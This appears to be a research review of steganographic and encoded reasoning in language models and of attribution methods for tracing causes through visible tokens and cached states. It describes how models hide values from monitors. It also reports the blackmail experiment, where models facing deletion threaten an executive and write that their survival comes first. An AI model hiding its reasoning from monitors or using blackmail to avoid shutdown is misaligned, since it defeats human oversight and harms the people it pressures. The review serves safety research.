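A model may be able to hide a message it has been given but not be able to calculate with hidden values. Schulz and colleagues tested these abilities separately and together. In the messaging test, the prompt supplied the values, and the model only had to hide them in an answer to an unrelated question. In the encoded-reasoning test, the model had to calculate the values step by step and write them in an obvious code, with no other question to answer. In the steganographic test, it had to calculate the values and hide them in its answer to an unrelated question as it went.

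The researchers switched off the models' usual chain of thought and had them do the hidden work in the answer, so that a failure would reflect the difficulty of the task rather than poor control over the chain of thought. They used GPT-5-mini to rate how suspicious each answer looked.

One hidden task was a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and the model has to follow it through a series of moves. As with the shuffles, a model of fixed depth probably can't follow the ball through arbitrarily long sequences without writing anything down. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, received instructions and two worked examples. Several could accurately hide values they were given without looking suspicious. When they also had to calculate the values, they got the first few right and guessed after that. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those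 first values internally and merely hid them in the text.

None of the eight models did better at the shell game with hidden reasoning than when answering immediately. Only GPT-5.5 did better with the obvious code.

Training gave similar results. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, to track a variable with two possible values through five changes. The model learned the obvious code almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps. In the steganographic version, after 760 steps, it got only 69 per cent of the values right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

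In reinforcement learning, a model can fail because it never comes across the right behaviour. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned six models on finished examples, with a running total of nine numbers as the hidden task. They counted the training steps each model needed to get 95 per cent of the hidden values right:

| Model | Messaging | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
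| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not reached in 10,000 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not reached in 21,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not reached in 2,000 |

All six models learned the obvious code within 200 steps. Results for steganographic reasoning were less consistent. For example, gpt-oss-120B learned it for the shell game after 1,900 steps but never learned it for the running total. Inkling, the largest model, failed to learn it, but this is weak evidence that it can't, because it had only twice as many steps as it had needed for messaging.

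Schulz and colleagues suggest that hiding a running calculation is difficult because the model has to read the last hidden value, update it, encode the new one and choose words that suit the visible answer, all in one forward pass. They present this as a hypothesis, since their experiments weren't designed to test it. *NEST*, which tested 34 models, gives a similar account of what the task requires.

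Their one clear exception fits the hypothesis. The visible task was to try various ways of packing a set of weighted items and report the best. Which packings a model tries hardly affects the visible answer, so it can use those choices for the hidden task. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to track a two-way state through 24 changes without an error in the hidden values. Its final answers were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when it answered immediately.

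The packing task also made training much easier. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to hide a nine-step calculation perfectly in about twenty steps of reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer, this model did no better than guessing, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was always right by step 30. The larger model adopted the code described in the prompt because it helped with the answer, although the reward didn't require it.

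The researchers tested whether the successful models used the values they had hidden by changing one of them and letting the model continue. After the first three or four values, no model got back to the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, and the others lost track. Schulz and colleagues call this good but inconclusive evidence that the models used the hidden values, because the change produces text the model wouldn't have written. A model may follow the text when it conflicts with an internal calculation but depend on that calculation at other times.

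### What current models can do without special training

Older models had fairly clear limits. Schulz and colleagues review work from 2025 in which Artur Zolkowski and colleagues found that frontier models could hide messages. The best result for hidden reasoning in that work was a model tracking a state with two possible values through a few changes. Schulz and colleagues repeated that experiment and concluded that the small gain in accuracy probably didn't come from hidden reasoning. According to *NEST*, Guo and colleagues found strong evidence that the models of the time lost accuracy when they reasoned in all but trivial ciphers.

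*NEST* found slightly more ability to hide reasoning. In 83 attempts at mathematics and maze problems, no model solved the problem while hiding its reasoning. Results were better on a simple counting task, where Claude Opus 4.5 got 92 per cent of the numbers right at one level of difficulty and the whole sequence right 54 per cent of the time at twice that level.

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 on hidden reasoning. Schulz and colleagues used their strongest training methods only on models below the frontier. In each setting where only some models learned to reason steganographically, those models tended to be the more capable ones, so we can't assume that the newest models have the same limits.

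There is evidence that models can hide messages. Clubic's *Une IA d’Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles* describes an experiment in which researchers asked Fable 5.1 to hide fifty short sentences in ordinary-looking pictures, without telling it how. A separate session of Fable, which saw only the pictures, recovered 39 of the sentences, and Astra recovered 44. The two models had no agreed key, although the instructions told them there might be a message. Because the sentences were supplied, the experiment tested messaging and doesn't show that either model can use hidden text to work something out.

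Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. It may be too hard, or ordinary training may do little to encourage it. Models may also have too little control over what they write in their chains of thought. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an OpenAI study of March 2026 in which 13 reasoning models altered their reasoning text as instructed in only 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of cases. Those models all date from 2025, and AISI has since found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving content out on request.

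### A code or a change of style

Reasoning models sometimes write clipped, ungrammatical or apparently meaningless text, and researchers disagree about why. Those who suspect a code can point out that training on final answers doesn't reward a model for keeping words to their usual meanings. Skaf and colleagues also showed that a model can start using a word or letter in a new sense and rely on it. But the same training doesn't reward good writing either, so a model's style may drift wherever the wording doesn't affect the answer. The text may also just be compressed, in which case a reader who knows the problem could fill in most of what is missing.

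*Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* found little sign of a code in text that models wrote under unusual constraints. If the models had been translating their working into the permitted tokens, many transcripts should have contained recognisable working, and those should have been more accurate than the ones that looked meaningless. Apart from a few selected examples, the researchers didn't find this pattern. Their best guess is that meeting the constraints competes with solving the problem. That agrees with Schulz and colleagues' hypothesis, but a model that drifts into odd language during training may behave differently from one told to follow strange instructions.

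An experiment could distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon writes "vex" and then answers 80. With gold in place of tungsten, it writes "lorn" and answers 85. A researcher can replace "vex" with "lorn" in the tungsten run, let the model recompute its states, and check the answer. If the answer changes to 85, the word carries the metal's atomic number or something equivalent. If it stays at 80 whatever word the researcher substitutes, "vex" may be a quirk of style, with the calculation passing through the cache, or it may be a record the model doesn't need because it can reread the question. Any other answer would be hard to interpret, since any strange word might disrupt the calculation.

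If the word does carry the number, the researcher can then test whether anyone else can read it. They can ask other models to translate the transcript into plain language, then give the translation to the original model. If accuracy stays the same and the translation contains "74", the odd text was shorthand that a monitor could learn. If no translation preserves the accuracy, the text may be a code that outsiders can't yet read, although a poor translator would produce the same result.

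Another way to decode the reasoning is to examine the model's internal states. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) introduces a model trained to reason opaquely, as a test case for recovering such reasoning without a key. The original model has to use its own code. If "vex" stands for 74, the model probably has to turn it back into something like 74 before adding 6. The logit lens might then show 74 in the middle layers, even though the number never appears in the text.

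## Why attribution over visible tokens can miss the cause

Replacing "vex" with "lorn" to see whether the answer changes is a simple form of *token attribution*, which traces an output to the visible tokens or sentences before it. Researchers use more elaborate forms on long chains of thought. A large effect is good evidence that the replaced text matters, but a small effect is weaker evidence that its position doesn't matter, because the cause may be in the cached states there instead of in the words.

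### Methods that score the text

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues used two early methods to test whether a model's answers depended on its chain of thought. For the first, they cut off each chain after one sentence, two sentences and so on, made the model answer, and compared that answer with the one it gave after the full chain. The chain changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. For the second, a language model rewrote one sentence of the chain to include a mistake, and the model being tested continued from there. The answer changed about 52 per cent of the time on algebra and 7 per cent on the easiest science questions, averaged over different places for the mistake.

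When the answer stays the same without some of the text, the model may have settled on that answer before writing the missing part, which is how Lanham and colleagues interpreted such cases. But the model may also have relied on that part in the original run and be able to do the same steps silently when it is missing. This has become more plausible since 2023, as models have become much better at answering without written reasoning.

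Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, point out that forcing an early answer also undervalues plans, which pay off only later in the chain. They therefore use *resampling*, in which the model goes back to the start of a sentence and writes everything from there again, 100 times. The score compares two distributions of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

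Here $A$ is the final answer when the model keeps sentence $S_i$, and $A'$ is the final answer when it instead writes a sentence $T_i$ with a different meaning. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

One study tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. The study used one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each problem, and these 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. It scored each sentence's importance in two ways. Calculations scored highest when the model was forced to answer partway through the chain, but plans and expressions of doubt scored higher when the rest of the chain was resampled.

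In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit usually takes four binary digits, so the model first leaned towards 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model started to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of eventually getting the right answer rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point doesn't show this rise, because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

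The same study measured attention between sentences. Some heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call *receiver heads*, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often plans, doubts and checks. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to have larger effects under resampling, but the correlation was only 0.22.

Attention weights don't establish causes, so the researchers also blocked attention to one sentence at a time, in every layer and head, and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. These scores correlated positively with the resampling scores in 19 of the 20 chains, with an average correlation of 0.20. For sentences fewer than five apart, the correlation was 0.34. The methods evidently measure related things, but they aren't interchangeable.

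Gradient methods are much cheaper. They estimate how the probability of an answer $a$ would respond to a small change in each token's input vector $e_i$. A common score is

$$g_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} \log P(a)$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give an estimated score for every token. These estimates are reliable only for small changes to the input, and replacing one word with another is a large change.

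### Stated reasons and real ones

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to test whether models act on the reasons they state. In their main scenario, a model acts as a company's assistant and reads emails saying that an executive will wipe it at five o'clock. Other emails show that the executive is having an affair. Some models blackmail the executive, and their chains of thought include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

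The researchers took 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled each sentence 100 times. A model may restate a deleted idea a few sentences later, so they kept resampling until the idea was gone from the whole chain. They define a sentence's *resilience* as the number of attempts this takes.

Self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed what the models did (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). For comparison, moving a two-way choice from 50 to 53 per cent gives a KL divergence of about 0.002, using natural logarithms. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects.

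The abstract of *Thought Branches* on the ICLR website concludes that these sentences are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". That is a fair conclusion about the sentences, but it is less safe to conclude that the prospect of being wiped had no influence. Removing a sentence from the chain leaves the emails in the prompt, so the model can still attend to them and to any later state they have influenced. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their black-box measures don't examine internal states and that the results don't settle whether the models were trying to preserve themselves.

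### The methods applied to a row of dots

The tungsten-and-carbon question shows how a score can miss such influences. Suppose a model retrieves 74 and 6 over ten dots, stores each number at several of them, and then answers 80. The researcher can also copy in states from the gold run, in which the answer is 85. The table gives the results expected in this imagined case.

| Method | What the researcher does | Expected score for the dots | What a transplant from the gold run would show |
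|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | removes the dots | zero if the model can also do the sum without them | 85 becomes more likely, so the model was using the dots when it had them |
| Corruption | replaces a dot with a comma | near zero, because the model can do the same work at the comma | the state at that position may matter even though the token doesn't |
| Resampling | lets the model write a dot again | no usable score if it always writes another dot | the states can vary while the dots stay the same |
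| Blocking attention | hides one dot from all later positions | near zero if other dots hold the same numbers | copying all the dots together has a larger effect than copying one |
| Gradients | estimates the effect of changing each input vector | probably low, with most of the credit going to "tungsten" and "carbon" | some of the influence of "tungsten" passes through the dots |

Blocking attention to all ten dots would also show that they matter, provided the model couldn't fall back on the question. But unlike the transplant, it wouldn't show that the dots carried information specific to the metal.

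### Ways of missing the cause

Text-based attribution compares versions of the text, so it can't detect a cause that differs between two runs while the text stays the same. The dots are the same in the tungsten and gold runs, so someone who compares only the visible tokens has to attribute the whole difference between 80 and 85 to the name of the metal in the question. That attribution is correct but incomplete, because it omits the retrieval and any part of the addition that the model did at the dots. The same thing can happen with ordinary words. When Kontonis and colleagues recomputed the states of a model's summaries, accuracy fell although the wording hadn't changed.

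Deleting or editing a sentence in a model's output also changes the model's internal states at later tokens. Suppose a model writes "Tungsten is 74", then a few sentences about carbon, then the sum of the two atomic numbers. If a researcher deletes the first sentence and runs the model on what remains, the model recomputes every later state without it, so the states for the sentences about carbon change even though their words don't. If the answer changes, the cause may be the missing words or the altered states. If the answer stays the same, the model may have retrieved 74 again while processing the sentences about carbon.

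Blocking attention has a similar problem. Bogdan and colleagues keep the text fixed and block attention to one sentence, aiming to isolate its direct effect on a later one. But they block it for all later tokens, including those between the two sentences. The model therefore computes the states in between without the first sentence, so the score also includes any influence that would have passed through those states.

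Redundancy makes important results look unimportant. Suppose two positions both hold 74. Losing both would lower the probability of 80 from 0.9 to 0.1, but losing only one has no effect, so each gets a score of zero. This isn't rare, since tests of cache eviction have shown that models store the values they are using in many places. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leo Gao found the same kind of overlap among written reasoning steps in 2023.

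Gao used *Shapley values*, which average a part's contribution over every possible order of adding the parts. In the example, the first position added raises the probability by 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.4. This divides the credit sensibly, but $n$ parts have $2^n$ combinations, so the calculation soon requires shortcuts. Shapley values also don't show whether the model read one copy or both in the original run.

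Attention scores can highlight where the model stored a result instead of where it derived it. A model might work out a value over several sentences and store it at the full stop at the end. Later heads that use the value attend to the full stop, which then looks more important than the derivation.

Resampling avoids some of these problems. Every continuation starts from the same text and the same cached states, so on average any difference in the outcome comes from the sentence the model writes next. But the score measures that sentence's total effect. A plan can affect the answer through the sentences that follow it, through cached states that those sentences don't express, or both, and the score doesn't show which. The version of the score that requires an idea to stay out of the whole chain also selects continuations partly by what happens later, and these may differ from the rest in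 other ways.

Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to decide whether to interview a job applicant, changing only the name on the application. In a statistical model, the kinds of sentence that appeared in the chain of thought accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the difference in decisions between names typical of Black women and those typical of White men. Resampling showed that some of these sentences affect the decision, such as those calling the applicant overqualified.

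The 77.5 per cent figure is harder to interpret because it comes from a regression rather than from resampling. The name might make the model write such a sentence, which then lowers the applicant's chances, or it might influence cached states that lead to both the sentence and the decision. The regression can't distinguish these two cases. In the second, removing the sentence would leave some of the bias in place.

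### When scores for the text are enough

Many practical questions concern only total effects. To find out whether a moment of doubt makes blackmail less likely, a researcher can resample until the model expresses doubt, then count how often blackmail follows. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the doubt affects the outcome through the words or through the model's internal states. It does matter when a monitor reads the text, because the monitor can only react to what the text contains.

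The limit on serial depth is also a reason to expect the visible text to affect the solution. If a model has to write down certain results, changing them should damage its solution, and a careful test should detect this. Macar and colleagues defend their conclusion about self-preservation with a related argument, that models often have to state their goals and conclusions when they reason about something complicated. This argument is less convincing for decisions that take only a few steps, such as a threat influencing the choice between two plans the model has already considered.

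Resampling also keeps the model close to its normal behaviour, which other interventions may not. Macar and colleagues compared resampled sentences, which the model wrote itself, with inserted ones, which were handwritten or taken from other chains. All were meant to discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, for instance by expressing doubt or mentioning the consequences. The inserted sentences mostly had effects near zero. The resampled ones had larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence the behaviour disappeared. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the inserted sentences had no visible effect on the next few lines of reasoning, compared with 11 per cent of the resampled ones.

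A researcher who used only handwritten edits would therefore have concluded that the text hardly mattered. Transplants could mislead in the same way, since they are artificial too.

### Tests that change the mechanism

To study this problem, Kang and colleagues at Brown University gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B sums of two three-digit numbers, such as 111 + 435. The model adds the second number in parts, writing 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers put 256 of these chains into the same format, changed a number in one step, and checked whether the model's next result changed to match.

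When a number in the model's written working was changed, the model's next result reflected the change 39.3 per cent of the time on average across the steps tested. For the second addition, where changing 511 to 611 should lead to 641, this happened in only 21.1 per cent of cases. The usual interpretation is that the model mostly ignores what it has written.

But the model may have detected the error. When Kang and colleagues let it continue freely and labelled 60 of the results by hand, it explicitly corrected the mistake in 73.3 per cent of them. In another 23.3 per cent it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, either by adding an unnecessary step that made the wrong number fit or by writing the correct sum at the end. It carried the error through to a wrong answer in only 3.3 per cent.

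To find out how the model had avoided the altered number, the researchers recorded its attention weights on 20 other sums with no errors, then made it use those weights on the altered chains. The result now matched the altered number 73.3 per cent of the time (coincidentally the same figure as for corrections). With weights from other altered chains, it matched only 14.7 per cent of the time, so imposing fixed weights didn't by itself cause the increase.

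A second experiment, in which the researchers changed the internal state instead of the token, supports this. The model's result mostly followed changes made between layers 5 and 19. When they changed an earlier layer, the model mostly kept its original result, presumably because later layers could still detect the problem and read from elsewhere.

The model evidently relied on the written number in normal runs more than the simple edit suggested. The 73.3 per cent figure isn't the true degree of reliance either, because the fixed weights kept the model from using routes it might otherwise have used. The experiments on attention and layers also focus on one step of an easy task, and the pattern was weaker in most of the other steps where it appeared.

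Transplants are open to the same objection. The copied states conflict with the question, so the model may read the question more than it normally would, and the transplant would then underestimate how much the model normally uses the dots. Kang and colleagues also cite work in which an intervention activated a route that the model doesn't normally use, which would produce an overestimate.

### Changing the text and the states separately

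Attribution can include the cache if it scores *nodes* instead of tokens. A node is a pair of a layer and a position, and researchers can replace its state without changing the token. Each token has one node per layer, so a dot could be important in layer 45 and unimportant in layer 10.

Before looking for individual nodes, it helps to know how much of an influence passes through the text and how much through the states. Macar and colleagues ran half of the experiment needed to measure this. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 questions where the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

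They then copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt with no hint and had the model finish the chain 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The text had therefore passed on some of the hint's influence, even though it never mentioned the hint, and that influence built up over many sentences. One small sign of it was that hinted models wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often, so they probably reconsidered their reasoning less.

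In this experiment the model recomputes the states of the copied sentences from a prompt without the hint, so anything the hint had added only to the states is lost. A two-by-two test would restore it. The researcher takes one text that the model wrote with the hint and one that it wrote without it. Each text appears once with states from the hinted prompt and once with states from the prompt without the hint. The prompt that the answer position can read never contains the hint. The percentages here are invented, and give the share of hinted answers:

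| | States computed without the hint | States computed with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Text written without the hint | 20 | 30 |
| Text written with the hint | 50 | 70 |

In this example, the hinted text alone adds 30 points and the hinted states alone add 10. Together they add 50, so 10 points appear only when both are present. Macar and colleagues' experiment provides the left-hand column.

The two prompts should be the same length because keys depend on position, so a neutral sentence of equal length can replace the hint. The researcher also needs many texts of each kind, since each is one random draw.

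The same design could clarify the blackmail result. One prompt would contain the threat to wipe the model, and the other a harmless email of the same length. If states computed with the threat made blackmail more likely while the chain of thought stayed the same, the threat would have had an influence that doesn't appear in the chain. Deleting sentences about survival from the chain can't rule out such an influence.

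### Following a route through the cache

To trace a particular route, researchers use *path patching*. Suppose the third dot reads the metal's identity from "tungsten" in layer 30, and the answer position reads the third dot in layer 45. The researcher tests this route in three steps:

1. Run the tungsten and gold questions and save all their states.
2. In the tungsten run, replace only what the third dot reads from the metal's name in layer 30, and recompute that dot up to layer 45. Every other position keeps its original states.
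3. Let the answer position, and no other, read the changed dot in layer 45, then compute the remaining layers.

If 85 becomes more likely, this route can carry the metal's influence. An ordinary transplant is less specific, because the changed state can also have an effect through other dots.

Several methods from 2026 attempt part of this. *SCIT* (Ding, Huang and Yang, 2026) separates the parts of the cache in models that reason in vectors instead of text. In one problem, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, leaving 5 red balls and 13 in total. In another version, she has 11 red balls left. If copying part of the second run's cache into the first makes the model add 11 to the 8 blue balls and answer 19, that part can carry the intermediate result, the number of red balls left.

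In a GPT-2 version of CODI, copying only the cached values from the hidden reasoning steps made the new answer beat the other candidates in nearly every case. Copying only the keys or only the current hidden state had much less effect. Replacing the same part of the cache with states from a random problem left the original answer in first place only 21 per cent of the time. The states were therefore both sufficient and necessary by the study's criteria.

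The location found in GPT-2 didn't carry over to larger models. In several 8-billion-parameter models, copying the cached states of the prompt transferred the answer at least 96.9 per cent of the time, and copying those of the hidden steps never did. The tests used simple generated problems and a short list of possible answers, which makes them very different from an ordinary chain of thought.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, examine written reasoning. They replace the states at the chain of thought with states from a run without one, layer by layer, and measure the fall in the log-probability of the answer, $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$. They do the same at randomly chosen positions outside the chain to get $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$. Leaving aside safeguards for very small values, their index for a layer is

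$$\mathrm{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

On 20 questions that need everyday reasoning, the average over layers ranged from zero for Qwen3-4B to 0.12 for a small mixture-of-experts model. The paper describes values near zero as bypass, but warns that the model may have read the chain in an earlier layer and moved the information to other positions.

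Their bypass also differs from the one at the dots. If a model did all its work at the dots, replacing the dots' states would damage the answer and the index would be high, even though the dots express nothing. A high index shows that the positions matter, but we would still need a two-by-two test to find out whether the words do.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied one hidden state at a time from a written chain of thought into a run that had to answer immediately. They tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 1,319 school-level word problems. Without a copied state, the models answered 9 and 20 per cent of the problems correctly when they had to answer immediately. For more than 99 per cent of the problems, at least one copied state led to the right answer, including most of those where the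 original chain had led to a wrong one.

That figure is easy to overrate because each problem allowed many attempts, one for each token in the chain at each of about half the layers, and a single success was enough for the problem to count. When the researchers replaced the states used in the successful attempts with random vectors of the same size, 20.7 per cent of those attempts still succeeded.

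The copied state also often made the model write out its reasoning again. States at verbs worked more often than states at the numbers in a calculation (42 per cent against 13 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B). Some states may therefore have prompted the model to reason in steps more than they supplied a partial solution. The result still shows that a token's role in the written calculation poorly predicts how useful its state can be.

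### The cost for a long answer

An answer of 10,000 tokens from a model with 60 layers has 600,000 nodes. To test one, the researcher replaces its state and recomputes the later positions in the higher layers. On average, this takes about a quarter of the work of processing the whole text, so testing every node once takes about as much work as processing the text 150,000 times, or 1.5 billion tokens.

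Resampling takes less compute, though still a lot. In Bogdan and colleagues' chains, a sentence averages about 29 tokens, so a 10,000-token chain has roughly 340 sentences. Generating 100 continuations from each sentence, averaging 5,000 tokens each, takes about 170 million tokens. The model has to generate the tokens in each continuation one at a time, whereas a transplant test can process known text in parallel.

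There are far more routes than nodes. In a 10,000-token generation, each layer has about 50 million pairs of an earlier and a later position, so 60 layers have about 3 billion connections, even without counting attention heads separately. A route like the one through the third dot combines two of these connections. Storage is a smaller problem. With DeepSeek V3's dimensions, the cache for 10,000 tokens takes up about 0.7 gigabytes and the full residual streams about 9 gigabytes.

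Researchers have so far reduced the computation required by testing fewer states. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a follow-up to Mehrafarin and colleagues' work, uses only three late layers of each model for this reason. This makes it practical to test every token in a chain, but it can miss influences that act in earlier layers.

Researchers can also group positions. If each group is one sentence in a band of ten layers, the 600,000 nodes become about 2,000 groups, and testing each once takes about 5 million tokens. The researcher can then divide the groups that matter. This search fails if two groups hold copies of the same result, because neither will seem to matter. Grouping positions by content as well is therefore safer. For example, every position where the logit lens shows 74 can go in one group. Brauer and colleagues did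 this at the dots and found that the remaining positions had little effect.

Gradients can help to choose the groups. If $s$ is a node's state in the tungsten run and $s'$ its state in the gold run, the estimated effect of a transplant is

$$(s' - s) \cdot \nabla_s \log P(a)$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all 600,000 nodes. Unlike gradients on the input vectors, the estimate can assign credit to a dot, because the dot's states differ between the two runs even though its token is the same. It assumes that effects are proportional to the change in a node's state, an assumption that often fails when one copy of a result can replace another. The most promising nodes therefore still need to be tested with real transplants.

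Finding the important states also doesn't reveal what they represent. Brauer and colleagues point out that switching to another lens that reads through the vocabulary wouldn't remove the logit lens's limits here. For example, a set of probabilities over several possible plans may not correspond to any one token. Attention patterns can also do part of a computation by selecting which position to read, in which case no single state contains the result. A transplant may show that such a computation affects the answer, but the researcher would need other methods to work out what the model computed.
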